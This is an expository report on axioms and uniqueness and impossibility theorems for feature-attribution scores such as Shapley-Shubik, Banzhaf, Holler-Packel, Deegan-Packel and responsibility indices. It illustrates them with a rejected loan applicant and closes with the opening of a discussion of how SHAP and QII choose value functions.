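s_[T](v_[T]) ≤ Σ sᵢ(v), summed over the features i in T,

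with equality if T is itself a but-for cause and none of its members belongs to a smaller one. Suppose the lender merges Credit and Bank into one field called Finances. Finances can flip our applicant's rejection alone, so it scores 1. Since {Bank, Credit} is a smallest cause for both of its members, their separate scores must also add up to 1.

The uniqueness proof starts with a decision that has a single cause T. If T has one member, unit efficiency gives it 1. If T has more, merging them produces a single feature that scores 1, so by contraction the members' scores add up to 1, and by symmetry each gets 1/|T|. All other features are null and get 0.

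When a decision has many causes, we can take any feature that belongs to at least one of them and imagine a second decision whose only cause is the smallest one containing that feature. Minimum size monotonicity requires the feature to have the same score in both decisions. We already know that its score in the imagined decision is one divided by the size of that cause, so its score in the original decision is the same, which is the responsibility index.

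The index also obeys contraction. Suppose a cause has five members, each with a score of 1/5, and we merge three of them. The cause now has three members, so the merged feature scores 1/3, which is less than its parts' combined score of 3/5. In general, merging t members of a cause of size k gives a score of 1/(k − t + 1), and the parts had a combined score of at least t/k. The inequality 1/(k − t + 1) ≤ t/k is equivalent to (t − 1)(k − t) ≥ 0, which holds for t between 1 and k.

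This proof is short because minimum size monotonicity builds in the claim that only the smallest cause matters. Together with symmetry, it makes the score depend only on that cause's size, k. Unit efficiency and contraction then give k × score = 1. A score of 1/k² would rank the features of any decision in the same order and satisfy every axiom except contraction, since the two members of a pair would score 1/4 each while the merged feature would score 1. Contraction therefore fixes how far apart the scores are.

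### Holler-Packel and Deegan-Packel: counting causes

*Minimal monotonicity* requires that if Mᵢ(v) ⊆ Mᵢ(v′), then sᵢ(v) ≤ sᵢ(v′), where Mᵢ is the set of all of feature i's causes. Equal sets of causes therefore give equal scores.

Viswanathan and Zick illustrate the axiom by deleting the last two of the lender's four rules. The model still rejects the applicant, but the only causes left are {Age, Purpose} and {Age, Credit}. Age has lost a cause and gained none, so its score should not rise. It falls from 0.375 to 0.25 on Holler-Packel and from 0.1875 to 0.125 on Deegan-Packel, and stays at 0.5 on responsibility. On Shapley-Shubik it rises from 0.417 to 0.667, because Age now belongs to every cause. It also rises on Banzhaf, from 0.625 to 0.75, and on Johnston, from 0.4375 to 0.5. The preprint reports a fall on Banzhaf and Johnston, but its figures after the deletion are half what the definitions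 give, apparently because the sets containing Bank were left out of the count but not the divisor. Viswanathan and Zick conclude that indices satisfying minimal monotonicity are better for comparing models, and the corrected figures strengthen their case.

Minimal monotonicity, symmetry and the null feature axiom leave many indices standing. An efficiency total picks one of them. Leaving out the divisor 2ⁿ⁻¹, which makes no difference to the argument, the totals are

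- for Holler-Packel, the sum of the sizes of the causes: Σ sᵢ(v) = Σ |S| over all S in M(v);
- for Deegan-Packel, the number of causes: Σ sᵢ(v) = |M(v)|.

Our applicant has four causes of two features each, so the scores must add up to 8 in one case and 4 in the other.

The proof is by induction on the number of causes. With a single cause T, features outside T score zero and features inside T all get the same score. That score is 1 if the scores sum to |T|, or 1/|T| if they sum to 1.

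For a decision with more causes, suppose we have already determined the scores for every decision with fewer. If a feature is missing from at least one cause, we can delete all the causes that don't contain it. The feature's own causes stay the same, so by minimal monotonicity its score does too, and we already know that score because fewer causes remain. The other features belong to every cause. They are interchangeable, so they all have the same score, and what remains of the total determines that score.

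Age's score illustrates the induction, which differs between the two indices only in the steps that use the total. Age is missing from {Bank, Credit}, so we delete that cause and keep the three pairs that contain Age. Purpose, Credit and Bank each belong to one of these pairs. For each of them, deleting the other two pairs gives a score of 1 under the Holler-Packel total and 1/2 under the Deegan-Packel total. The total for all three pairs is 6 for Holler-Packel and 3 for Deegan-Packel, so Age gets 6 − 3 = 3 on Holler-Packel and 3 − 3/2 = 3/2 on Deegan-Packel. Dividing by 8 gives the 0.375 and 0.1875 in the earlier table.

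### Young's theorem and the indices of critical features

The best-known theorem of this kind is the economist Peyton Young's characterisation of the Shapley value, from 1985. It applies to all value functions that give the empty set zero, including those that take values other than 0 and 1. Its central axiom is *strong monotonicity*. If

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ≥ v′(S ∪ {i}) − v′(S)

for every set S without i, then sᵢ(v) ≥ sᵢ(v′), and if the two sides are always equal, so are the scores. A feature's score thus depends only on what the feature adds. The Shapley value is the only index that satisfies strong monotonicity, symmetry and efficiency with total v(N), the value of the full set. Uniqueness needs only the part about equality, which Young, as *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value* (2023) quotes him, considered "a type of independence condition rather than a monotonicity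 condition".

*Young's axiomatization of the Shapley value* (Pintér, 2008) proves the theorem by linking any game to a fully symmetric one, changing the game at each step without changing what one chosen player adds. The lender with two rules needs only one step. We can ignore Bank, which doesn't affect that lender's decision. Age adds nothing to the empty set and adds 1 to {Purpose}, to {Credit} and to the two together. It adds the same amounts in an invented game where single features have value 0, pairs have value 1 and all three features have value 2. In the invented game, the three features are interchangeable and share a total of 2, so each scores 2/3. Since Age adds the same amounts in both games, it must also score 2/3 in the original. Purpose and Credit share the remaining 1/3 equally, so they score 1/6 each.

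Viswanathan and Zick state the theorem with the null feature axiom, but Pintér shows it is not needed. A feature that never adds anything contributes the same amounts as it would in a game where every set has value zero. In that game, symmetry and efficiency force its score to be zero.

A parallel theorem for the Banzhaf index requires the scores to add up to what Viswanathan and Zick call *total power*, which is the sum of every feature's average added effect over all sets of the other features. In the invented game each feature adds 3/4 on average, so the total is 9/4 and each feature scores 3/4. Age then scores 3/4 in the original game too, instead of 2/3. So the axioms for Shapley and Banzhaf differ only in the total they require, as do those for Holler-Packel and Deegan-Packel.

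For simple games, Viswanathan and Zick restate strong monotonicity in terms of quasi-minimal causes. If a feature is critical in v′ in every set where it is critical in v, its score in v′ must be at least as high as in v. The preprint adds that the two scores are equal if the feature has the same *minimal* causes in both games, which appears to be a misprint for "quasi-minimal". Adding the cause {3} to a game whose only cause is {1, 2} does not change feature 1's minimal causes but lowers its score on all three indices of critical features. Therefore, none of the three would satisfy the axiom as printed, although the preprint states that all of them do.

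Even the corrected axiom does not give a uniqueness theorem for simple games, and Viswanathan and Zick say that no such result exists. The full set in the invented game has value 2, but flipping a yes-or-no decision can only count as 1, so the proof uses a game that no lender's decision could produce. Pintér warns that a characterisation can hold for one class of games and fail for another. For example, Shapley's original axioms single out his value among games in which adding players never lowers the value, but not among games in which adding players always raises it. Young's theorem therefore supports Shapley-Shubik as part of a rule for all games, but leaves open whether another rule, defined only for simple games, could satisfy the same axioms.

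Johnston's index divides a point among the critical features of a set. In a general game, where features add varying amounts, being critical has no clear counterpart, so we cannot use Young's wider class of games. The induction used for Deegan-Packel does not work within simple games either. Any collection of causes in which none contains another is the full set of but-for causes of some simple game, so we still have such a set after deleting some of them. But deleting quasi-minimal causes can leave a list that no simple game has. Suppose we keep only those in which Age is critical: {Age, Purpose}, {Age, Credit}, {Age, Bank}, {Age, Purpose, Credit} and {Age, Purpose, Bank}. In any simple game with these causes, {Age, Credit, Bank} can also flip the decision. Since {Credit, Bank} no longer can, Age is critical in {Age, Credit, Bank}, which is missing from the list.

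Viswanathan and Zick avoid the obstacle by allowing almost any list of sets and almost any choice of critical features in each set, even if no decision could produce them. In this wider class, an extension of Johnston's index is the only index that satisfies the corresponding axioms, with scores that add up to the number of listed sets divided by 2ⁿ⁻¹. Like Young's theorem, this result does not rule out another index that is defined only for real decisions.

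### Does the total justify anything?

| Index | What the monotonicity axiom compares | What the scores must add up to | Total for the applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | size of the feature's smallest cause | no total; unit efficiency and contraction instead | 2 |
| Holler-Packel | the feature's causes | sum of the sizes of the causes, over 2ⁿ⁻¹ | 1 |
| Deegan-Packel | the feature's causes | number of causes, over 2ⁿ⁻¹ | 0.5 |
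| Shapley-Shubik | what the feature adds to each set | value of the full set | 1 |
| Banzhaf | what the feature adds to each set | total power | 1.5 |
| Johnston | quasi-minimal causes where the feature is critical | number of quasi-minimal causes, over 2ⁿ⁻¹ | 0.875 |

The choice of total can affect how features rank, because the axiom prescribes a total for every possible decision and monotonicity links the decisions to one another. For a single decision alone, the total would only set the scale. The acceptance of the 30-year-old discussed earlier had the minimal sufficient sets {Age, Purpose}, {Credit} and {Bank}. With the other axioms unchanged, all four features tie at 1 if the scores must add up to the sum of the sets' sizes, which is 4 here. If the scores must add up to the number of sets, which is 3, Credit and Bank score twice as much as Age and Purpose.

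It is hard to see why 4 would be the right total unless one already believes in the Holler-Packel index. Biradar and colleagues write the total by counting the minimal sufficient sets that contain each feature and adding up those counts, which gives the sum of the Holler-Packel scores. Viswanathan and Zick concede that the total's value is not intuitively obvious and say that it serves mainly to keep the scores bounded.

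The circularity goes further, because the induction uses only the value of the total. If an index satisfies minimal monotonicity, symmetry and the null feature axiom, we can prescribe the sum of its scores as the total, and the same proof shows that no other index satisfies all four axioms. This works for responsibility, since a feature's smallest cause cannot get larger when the feature gains causes. It also works for a perverse index that gives a feature |S| points for every cause S it belongs to. With the causes {Age, Purpose} and {Credit}, this index gives Age 2 and Credit 1, although Credit can flip the decision alone and Age cannot. The uniqueness theorem is therefore no argument for Holler-Packel, since the same proof would single out the perverse index too.

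Deegan-Packel's total is easier to justify because we can state it without mentioning any scores, as one point for each cause. Someone could find this rule reasonable before knowing which index it leads to. They could also object that a cause requiring five changes should be worth less than a cause requiring one.

Bienvenu and colleagues study the whole family of scores that includes both indices. They work with databases and ask which stored facts are responsible for a query being answered "yes". A *minimal support* is a set of facts that is enough for that answer but would not be if any fact were removed. It corresponds to a cause in this report. A fact's score is the sum of the weights of the minimal supports that contain it, and each support's weight depends on its size. A weight of 1 gives the Holler-Packel index, and a weight of one divided by the size gives the Deegan-Packel index.

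They also prove that every score in the family is the Shapley value of some game. In the game for Deegan-Packel, the value of a set is the number of causes it contains, rather than 1 if it contains any. When features arrive in random order, each cause adds a point as its last member arrives. Each of its k members is equally likely to be last, so each member gets 1/k of a point on average from that cause, and Age gets 3/2 from its three pairs. *Responsibility Measures for Conjunctive Queries with Negation* (2026) extends the construction to queries that also ask for the absence of facts. Someone who accepts Shapley's axioms can therefore still arrive at Deegan-Packel. Choosing between it and Shapley-Shubik means choosing how to turn a decision into a game, and those axioms apply only after that choice.

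Bienvenu and colleagues examine what Shapley's axioms mean when outcomes are only "yes" or "no". They keep symmetry and strengthen the null axiom, so that irrelevant facts score zero and all relevant facts score more than zero. *Shapley Value Computation in Ontology-Mediated Query Answering* (2024) ranks this two-way version as arguably the most critical property. The two-way version also rules out the index that gives every feature zero. Under Viswanathan and Zick's one-way version, only an efficiency axiom does so. Bienvenu and colleagues call linearity "nonsensical" in this setting. It requires the scores for two games to add up to the scores for their sum, but two games worth 1 each have a sum worth 2, and no yes-or-no question has that value. They also doubt that the scores should always total 1, since adding any relevant fact would then change the scores of all the others.

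The usual substitute for linearity in simple games is the *transfer* axiom, which requires a feature's scores in "v or w" and "v and w" to have the same sum as its scores in v and w. Suppose Age alone flips the decision in v and Bank alone flips it in w. Age's Shapley-Shubik scores are 1 and 0 in the original games and 1/2 in each combined game, so the sums match. Its Deegan-Packel scores are also 1 and 0 in the original games, but 1 and 1/2 in the combined games, so transfer separates the two indices. Bienvenu and colleagues do not find the axiom obviously desirable, and they say that their weighted sums satisfy it in any case. It is also hard to say why an applicant should care about it.

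### Where the other axioms fit badly

Only the null feature axiom and the monotonicity axioms have causal content, since they link a score directly to what could have changed the decision. But the reasons for adopting one of these axioms can conflict with another. Bienvenu and colleagues propose that, other things being equal, a fact should score higher if it belongs to more minimal supports or to smaller ones. They criticize an older responsibility measure because a fact in one minimal support of size two can tie with a fact in two such supports. Minimum size monotonicity requires ties of this kind, such as the one between Age and Purpose. Someone who finds that tie wrong has a reason to reject the responsibility index that is unrelated to scale.

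Holler-Packel and Deegan-Packel each have a similarly direct property that their characterisations do not use. Under Holler-Packel, a feature that belongs to more causes never scores lower, whichever causes they are. Under Deegan-Packel, replacing one of a feature's causes with a proper subset that still contains the feature raises its score. If {Age, Purpose, Credit} shrinks to {Age, Purpose}, Age's share of that cause rises from 1/3 to 1/2, while its Holler-Packel score stays the same. These properties describe how the two indices differ in terms that a user could judge.

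Symmetry seems beyond dispute, but what it implies depends on what v leaves out. When the simpler lender's only cause is {Bank, Credit}, symmetry requires both features to score the same. Yet the applicant might be able to move money into her account within a week but need years to build a credit score. A larger balance might also improve her credit score, in which case Bank arguably deserves more of the responsibility. v contains none of this information, so no symmetric index computed from v can reflect it. One can keep symmetry and treat the omission as a flaw in v, or add information about the features and accept that they differ in more than name.

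Contraction is more contentious. Its equality clause requires the scores of a cause's parts to add up to the score of the whole, although no part has any effect without the rest. The Banzhaf index gives features lower scores for this dependence. Each member of a single three-feature cause scores 1/4, for a total of 3/4, while the merged feature scores 1. Shapley-Shubik also violates contraction. If any two of three features can flip a decision, each scores 1/3, but a feature made by merging two of them scores 1. Such gains are a familiar reason for parties to form a voting bloc, and a score meant to reveal them ought to violate the axiom.

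Contraction also limits only how much merging features can add to the scores, so splitting a feature can still inflate them. Suppose changing Bank alone can flip a decision, and the lender replaces it with separate fields for savings and checking, either of which can flip the decision alone. Each field has a responsibility of 1, so the total for money rises from 1 to 2, although the applicant's situation is the same.

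### The case for stating axioms anyway

Biradar and colleagues deliberately do not specify what counts as more relevant in their monotonicity axiom, or what total the scores must add up to in their efficiency axiom. They say that there are several reasonable ways to specify these, each leading to a different measure, although some combinations cannot be satisfied. *Tractable Responsibility Measures for Ontology-Mediated Query Answering* (2025) makes a similar point about the properties proposed for databases, which several different measures satisfy. Viswanathan and Zick likewise decline to recommend one index over the others.

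Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that when two methods explain the same prediction differently, asking which is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. On this view, stating the axioms shows where the disagreement comes from and turns a dispute that no experiment could resolve into a modelling decision. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks that found substantial disagreement, with a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction.

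This defence is convincing only where people can judge an axiom without first looking at the scores it produces. The applicant, the lender and a regulator could argue sensibly about whether Age should outrank Purpose because it belongs to three causes instead of one. Before they could argue sensibly about whether the scores should add up to eight or to four, someone would have to restate that as a question about how much a cause that requires many changes should count relative to one that requires few.

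## Which of these axioms cannot hold together?

In the preprint on but-for causes, Biradar, Viswanathan and Zick proved that no score can satisfy minimal monotonicity, symmetry and the null feature axiom while also adding up to 1 across all features. The applicant can read scores that add up to 1 as percentages. On the Shapley-Shubik index, for instance, Age has 42% of the influence on her rejection and Purpose has 8%. Minimal monotonicity seems just as reasonable a requirement, since it asks only that a feature's score not fall when the feature gains causes, and not change when its causes stay the same. Biradar and colleagues repeat the impossibility result for minimal sufficient sets and call it somewhat surprising. Other impossibility results concern scores computed from a dataset of past decisions, or scores for complex models, but this one holds even for tiny models whose causes are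 all known.

### Two proofs

The published proof uses four features. If a decision has the single cause {1, 2}, features 3 and 4 are null and score zero, so features 1 and 2 share the total of 1, and by symmetry each gets 1/2. If another decision has two causes, {1, 2} and {3, 4}, features 1 and 2 have the same causes as before, so by minimal monotonicity each still gets 1/2. By the same reasoning from a decision whose only cause is {3, 4}, features 3 and 4 also get 1/2 each, so the scores add up to 2 instead of 1.

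The proof does not really need symmetry. No matter how features 1 and 2 divide their total of 1, that total stays the same when the second cause appears, and features 3 and 4 add another 1.

Two features are also enough, by a shorter argument that neither paper gives. Suppose a credit-only lender accepts anyone with a credit score over 700, a balance-only lender accepts anyone with more than 300,000 in the bank, and a lenient lender accepts anyone who meets either condition. All three reject our applicant. At the credit-only lender, {Credit} is the only cause. Bank is null and scores 0, so Credit must score 1. Likewise, Bank must score 1 at the balance-only lender. At the lenient lender, {Credit} and {Bank} are both causes. Credit has the same causes there as at the credit-only lender, and Bank the same as at the balance-only lender, so each still scores 1 and the total is 2. If a lender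 accepted anyone who met at least one of ten such conditions, the total would be 10.

Minimal monotonicity conflicts with requiring the scores to add up to a fixed total. Minimal monotonicity makes a feature's score depend only on its own causes, but a fixed total forces that score to fall when other features gain causes of their own and their scores rise.

### Why other totals fail

Biradar, Viswanathan and Zick add that it does not help to replace 1 with another number, or to let the total depend on the number of features or on v(N), the value of the full set. If the total were c, Credit would score c at the credit-only lender and Bank would score c at the balance-only lender. Both would keep c at the lenient lender, so 2c would have to equal c. The only solution is c = 0, and then every feature scores zero for every decision, because minimal monotonicity and the null feature axiom together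 rule out negative scores. A total based on the number of features or on v(N) would fail in the same way, because both are the same for all three lenders.

Even a total that depends on the causes can fail. For example, the size of the smallest cause is 1 at all three lenders, so it is no better than a constant. When two groups of causes share no features, the total for both groups together must be the sum of their separate totals. The number of causes, which is the Deegan-Packel total, meets this condition, and so does the sum of their sizes, which is the Holler-Packel total.

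If a model rejects everybody, no feature causes its decisions, so every feature is null and the scores add up to 0. Any axiom that fixes the total at 1 has to exempt such models.

### What it costs to give up each axiom

If we give up the fixed total, we can still use responsibility, Holler-Packel and Deegan-Packel, among other scores, but the scores are no longer shares. At the lenient lender, Credit and Bank each correctly have a responsibility of 1, because changing either one would have changed the decision. Someone used to percentages could easily misread a score of 1 as meaning that nothing else mattered.

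Dividing each score by the sum of all the scores restores the percentages, but it also brings back the conflict. Credit's rescaled score is 1 at the credit-only lender and 1/2 at the lenient one, although its causes are the same. Game theorists often rescale in this way. *Which criteria qualify power indices for applications?* (2018) defines the Public Good index as the Holler-Packel count divided by the sum of the sizes of all the minimal winning coalitions, and considers efficiency relevant when the aim is to measure the relative distribution of power.

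*Mergeable weighted majority games and characterizations of some power indices* (2024) characterises the rescaled indices by efficiency, symmetry, the null player axiom and a *mergeability* axiom, which replaces minimal monotonicity. Mergeability applies to two games that can be combined without losing any minimal winning coalition. For the rescaled Deegan-Packel index, the scores in the combined game are the average of the scores in the two original games, weighted by each game's number of causes. The lenient lender combines the other two, so Credit's score is the average of 1 and 0.

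Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index*, derive nearly the same index in a different way. They observe that when two sets of features both fail to guarantee a decision, one can still rule out more ways of changing it. Their value function therefore gives a set of fixed features credit for each but-for cause it blocks by including at least one member, and divides the total by the number of causes. If every cause counts equally, the Shapley value of this function is the rescaled Deegan-Packel index, because when features are fixed in random order, the first member of a cause to be fixed blocks it, and each of its k members is equally likely to come first. This score satisfies Shapley's axioms for that value function but violates minimal monotonicity, because the divisor also counts causes that do not contain the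 feature.

Their main version weights each cause by the number of inputs that flip the decision by changing exactly the features in that cause. In their three-feature example, the cause {1, 2} has one such input, {1, 3} has four and {2, 3} has two. If the causes count equally, all three features tie. With the weights, feature 3 scores 1, feature 1 scores 5/6 and feature 2 scores 1/2. These scores add up to 7/3, so the weighting also loses the fixed total.

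If we drop the null feature axiom, the remaining axioms can be satisfied, but only by an equal split in which each of n features scores 1/n. The three lenders show why for two features. Let b be Bank's score at the credit-only lender, where it is irrelevant, and c be Credit's score at the balance-only lender, where it is irrelevant. Since the total is 1, Credit scores 1 − b at the credit-only lender and Bank scores 1 − c at the balance-only lender. Both keep these scores at the lenient lender, so (1 − b) + (1 − c) = 1, which gives 1 − b = c. Credit therefore scores the same at the lender that uses only credit as at the lender that ignores it. Similar algebra works for any larger number of features. Minimal monotonicity and a fixed total are therefore compatible only if each feature's score is the same for every decision that can be changed, and symmetry then makes all the scores equal. Our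 applicant's four features would each score 25%, whatever the lender's rules.

The choice is therefore between minimal monotonicity and the fixed total. Giving up minimal monotonicity leaves Shapley-Shubik and the rescaled indices. One defence of giving it up is that power lies in being critical. *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores* (Létoffé, Huang and colleagues, 2024) quotes Shapley and Shubik to this effect and adapts the idea to features. A feature's importance then depends on its chance of being critical for a set that is sufficient for the prediction. At the lenient lender, Credit is not critical once Bank may change too, so someone who accepts this idea of importance should expect Credit to lose influence when Bank becomes an alternative.

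Banzhaf and Johnston satisfy neither of the competing axioms. With four features and the single cause {1, 2}, feature 1 is critical in the four sets that contain both 1 and 2, so its Banzhaf score is 4/8 = 0.5. Its Johnston score is half that, 0.25, because feature 2 is also critical in each of those sets. If {3, 4} becomes a cause too, feature 1 is no longer critical in the full set, and its scores drop to 0.375 and 0.1875 even though its own causes are the same. The total also changes, with the sum of the four Banzhaf scores rising from 1 to 1.5. Any argument for these two indices therefore needs a different basis, such as Banzhaf's interpretation as a probability.

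### The loan model with two rules

Deleting the last two of the lender's four rules leaves the causes {Age, Purpose} and {Age, Credit}. Age loses one of its three causes and Purpose keeps its only one, so minimal monotonicity requires that Age's score not rise and Purpose's stay the same.

| Index | Age, four rules | Age, two rules | Purpose, four rules | Purpose, two rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
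| Responsibility | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Holler-Packel | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Holler-Packel, rescaled to total 1 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Deegan-Packel | 0.1875 | 0.125 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| Shapley-Shubik | 0.417 | 0.667 | 0.083 | 0.167 |
| Banzhaf | 0.625 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Johnston | 0.4375 | 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0.125 |

Age's Shapley-Shubik score rises because the competing features lose more than Age does. With four rules, Age is the decisive feature in 10 of the 24 orders. With two rules, it is no longer decisive when it comes second after Bank, which removes two orders. But Credit and Bank can no longer flip the decision without Age, so Age becomes decisive in the two orders where it comes third after both of them and in all six where it comes last, bringing its count to 16.

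Purpose is an even clearer violation, because its score doubles on all three indices of critical features and on the rescaled Holler-Packel index, although its own causes have not changed. The preprint's Banzhaf and Johnston figures don't show this doubling because those for the two-rule model are half what they should be.

The higher Age scores describe the new model fairly, because with two rules, no change gets the applicant the loan unless it includes her age. But the rise from 0.417 to 0.667 came even though the lender has given age fewer ways to affect her rejection, so it is not evidence that the lender has added any.

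### The six indices against the axioms

Four more axioms help distinguish the indices. The first two are properties of Holler-Packel and Deegan-Packel that their characterisations do not use. *Count monotonicity* requires a feature's score to depend only on the number of its causes, and never to fall as that number rises. *Individual set monotonicity* requires the score to rise when one of the feature's causes shrinks but still contains the feature. The simple-game version of strong monotonicity compares the sets in which a feature is critical. *Local monotonicity*, which *The cost of getting local monotonicity* (2014) studies for voting games, compares two features of the same decision. If replacing feature j with feature i in a set that flips the decision always gives another set that flips it, then i must score at least as high as j.

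| Index | Total always 1 | Minimal | Count | Individual set | Strong | Local |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | no | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| Holler-Packel | no | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Deegan-Packel | no | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| Shapley-Shubik | yes | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Banzhaf | no | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Johnston | no | no | no | no | yes | yes |

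The last five columns are monotonicity axioms. All six indices also satisfy symmetry and the null feature axiom.

Count monotonicity implies minimal monotonicity, because a feature that gains causes without losing any has more of them. Only Holler-Packel satisfies count monotonicity. Under Deegan-Packel, a feature whose only cause is {1} scores twice as much as one whose only cause is {1, 2}. Individual set monotonicity requires this difference, but count monotonicity rules it out because both features have one cause, so the two axioms are incompatible. Responsibility violates both axioms. It depends only on the size of a feature's smallest cause, so changing a larger cause has no effect.

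Responsibility is the only index in the table that satisfies minimal, strong and local monotonicity, but it does so because it discards a lot of information. Age's responsibility is still 0.5 after the two rules are deleted, so a user who sees only this score cannot tell that Age has lost a cause.

### Which axiom to keep

If the applicant wants to know which of her features mattered most, she needs an axiom that compares two features in one decision. Minimal monotonicity doesn't help, because it compares the same feature in two decisions. Making the scores total 1 doesn't interfere with the comparison, because dividing all the scores for one decision by the same number preserves their order and ratios.

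Biradar, Viswanathan and Zick define such a version of minimal monotonicity for their sampling methods. If every cause that contains feature i also contains feature j, then i must not score higher than j. Huang and colleagues consider a similar property, defined on minimal sufficient sets, alongside efficiency. All six indices satisfy the version based on but-for causes. Shapley-Shubik, Banzhaf and Johnston do so because, when the condition on i and j holds, j is critical in every set where i is critical. This version therefore does not conflict with a fixed total, but it orders few pairs of features. It requires Age to score at least as high as Purpose, because the only cause that contains Purpose also contains Age. It does not rank Age against Credit, since {Bank, Credit} contains Credit but not Age.

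Local monotonicity settles more, and it seems the better axiom to keep for ranking features within a decision. Age can replace Credit in any set that flips the applicant's rejection, so the axiom requires Age to score at least as high. Holler-Packel and Deegan-Packel happen to comply in her case, but they can violate the axiom badly. If the causes are {1}, {2, 3}, {2, 4} and {2, 5}, feature 1 can replace feature 2 in any set that flips the decision, yet it scores lower on both indices. *Lexicographic Ranking based on Minimal Winning Coalitions* (2022) gives a milder case, in which two players tie on the Holler-Packel (Public Good) index although one wins with every coalition that the other wins with. Deegan-Packel breaks that tie in favour of the stronger player, who belongs to smaller minimal winning coalitions, so weighting causes by size helps in some cases but doesn't remove the problem.

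Minimal monotonicity matters more when comparing two models. A developer who wants to check that a revision has reduced the influence of age needs a score that cannot rise merely because other features lost influence. The developer loses little by giving up the fixed total, since there is no particular reason for both models' scores to add up to the same number. Comparing the Age percentages of two applicants rejected by the same model raises the same problem, because their rejections have different sets of causes.

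Minimal monotonicity still allows some misleading comparisons, as a second pair of models shows. Biradar and colleagues replace the original lender with one that accepts people under 20 who have more than 25,000 in the bank, and people with a credit score over 700 who have more than 100,000. This lender also rejects our applicant. The minimal sufficient sets are {Age, Bank} and {Age, Credit}, both of which were on the original lender's list. Since Age belongs to the same minimal sufficient sets as before, minimal monotonicity requires its score to stay the same. But the applicant has 50,000 in the bank, so being under 20 would be enough to get her a loan from the new lender, whereas the original lender would have required another change too.

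The but-for causes are now {Age} and {Bank, Credit}, so Age belongs to one cause instead of three. Its Holler-Packel score falls to a third of its previous value and its Deegan-Packel score to two thirds, even though age can now change the decision alone. Minimal monotonicity permits this because neither the old nor the new list of Age's causes contains the other. Strong monotonicity forbids it because Age is still critical in all five sets where it was critical before, and now in {Age} as well. Age's Shapley-Shubik score rises from 0.417 to 0.667, as it did when the lender deleted two rules, but this time the rise reflects age's new ability to change the decision alone.

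A developer who sees only that Age's Shapley-Shubik score rose from 0.417 to 0.667 therefore cannot tell which of the two revisions happened. The responsibility index on but-for causes distinguishes them, because it stays at 0.5 after the rules are deleted but rises to 1 at the new lender. For comparing models, reporting an unscaled count of causes and the size of the smallest cause is safer than relying on a single percentage.

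## Which axioms do SHAP, LIME and gradient methods violate?

SHAP starts from the model's average output when some features take random values. LIME fits a simple model to the black box near the point of interest, and gradient methods use the slope of the output. These are the most widely used explanation methods, but they do not start from but-for causes, and each violates some axiom that sounds hard to reject. Whether SHAP violates a given axiom can depend on the game used to state the axiom.

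### Replacing features at random

*Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (Datta, Sen and Zick, 2016) describes a moving company that screens job applicants with software. Gender and the ability to lift heavy weights are correlated with each other and with being hired. When an analyst replaces the gender on every woman's application with a random value, the number of women approved stays the same. Randomizing lifting ability instead raises women's hiring by 20%. The software therefore uses lifting ability and not gender. This matters legally because the company may be able to defend a strength requirement as a business necessity.

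*Quantitative Input Influence* (QII) is the change in a quantity of interest after such a replacement. For a single applicant, the quantity can be the decision she receives, and a feature's influence is then the probability that redrawing it changes that decision. This measure has the usual problem with changing one feature at a time. In a dataset of people's incomes, Datta and colleagues found that for more than half of 19,537 individuals, no single feature had any influence. They therefore redraw sets of features, let v(S) be the probability that redrawing the set S changes the decision, and divide the credit among the features with the Shapley value.

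The QII paper justifies the Shapley value by Young's theorem. Shapley's own proof used an additivity axiom, which the paper says makes little intuitive sense for influence. The efficiency axiom makes the scores add up to the probability that a randomly drawn person gets a different decision from the applicant's. According to Viswanathan and Zick, an appendix to the QII paper already suggested that the Deegan-Packel index might suit causal explanation better than the Shapley value.

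Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP defines v(S) as the model's average output when the features in S are held at the applicant's values. Its scores add up to f(x) − E[f(X)], the applicant's output minus the average output. SHAP and QII give the same scores, up to sign, if both draw the unfixed features in the same way, without regard to the fixed ones. This is because QII's value for S is the size of the change in SHAP's average when the features in S are no longer fixed, while the other features stay fixed. The two games are therefore duals, apart from a minus sign for rejections, and a game and its dual have the same Shapley value.

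Lundberg and Lee also conclude that only the Shapley value satisfies *local accuracy* (efficiency), *missingness* (absent features score zero) and *consistency* (a form of strong monotonicity), so any other additive method must violate local accuracy or consistency. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) found that this uniqueness theorem mistakenly leaves out symmetry. Suppose a lender accepts only applicants who pass three independent tests, and hardly anyone passes any of them. A score that always fixes the three features in the same order gives the last one nearly all the credit for an acceptance. This score has all three properties but differs from the Shapley value, which gives each feature about a third of the credit.

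### Three value functions

Even with symmetry restored, the theorem applies only once somebody has chosen v. A model needs a value for every input, so one has to decide what happens to the features outside S. There are three common choices, where x is the point of interest, X is a random input and x′ is a reference input called a *baseline*:

- **Single baseline:** v(S) = f(x_S, x′_{N∖S}). The other features take the baseline's values.
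- **Marginal:** v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_{N∖S})]. One draws the other features from the population without regard to the values in S.
- **Conditional:** v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. One draws them only from people who match the applicant on S.

The rejected applicant (22, real estate, 0, 50,000) illustrates the first choice. One possible baseline is an accepted applicant who is 31, has a credit score of 750 and otherwise matches her. Changing either the baseline's age or its credit score to hers is enough for a rejection, so the Shapley value gives Age and Credit −1/2 each. A different baseline, aged 22 with a credit score of 750 and 400,000 in the bank, gives Credit and Bank −1/2 each and Age zero. In general, when the baseline differs from the applicant in exactly one but-for cause, the method divides the decision equally among that cause's members, and the other causes have no effect on the scores.

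Sundararajan and Najmi consider this flexibility useful because a baseline that shares the applicant's unchangeable features limits the explanation to features she can change. Viswanathan and Zick object that it biases the explanation towards whichever features the baseline happens to change. Averaging over randomly drawn baselines removes that bias and gives marginal SHAP.

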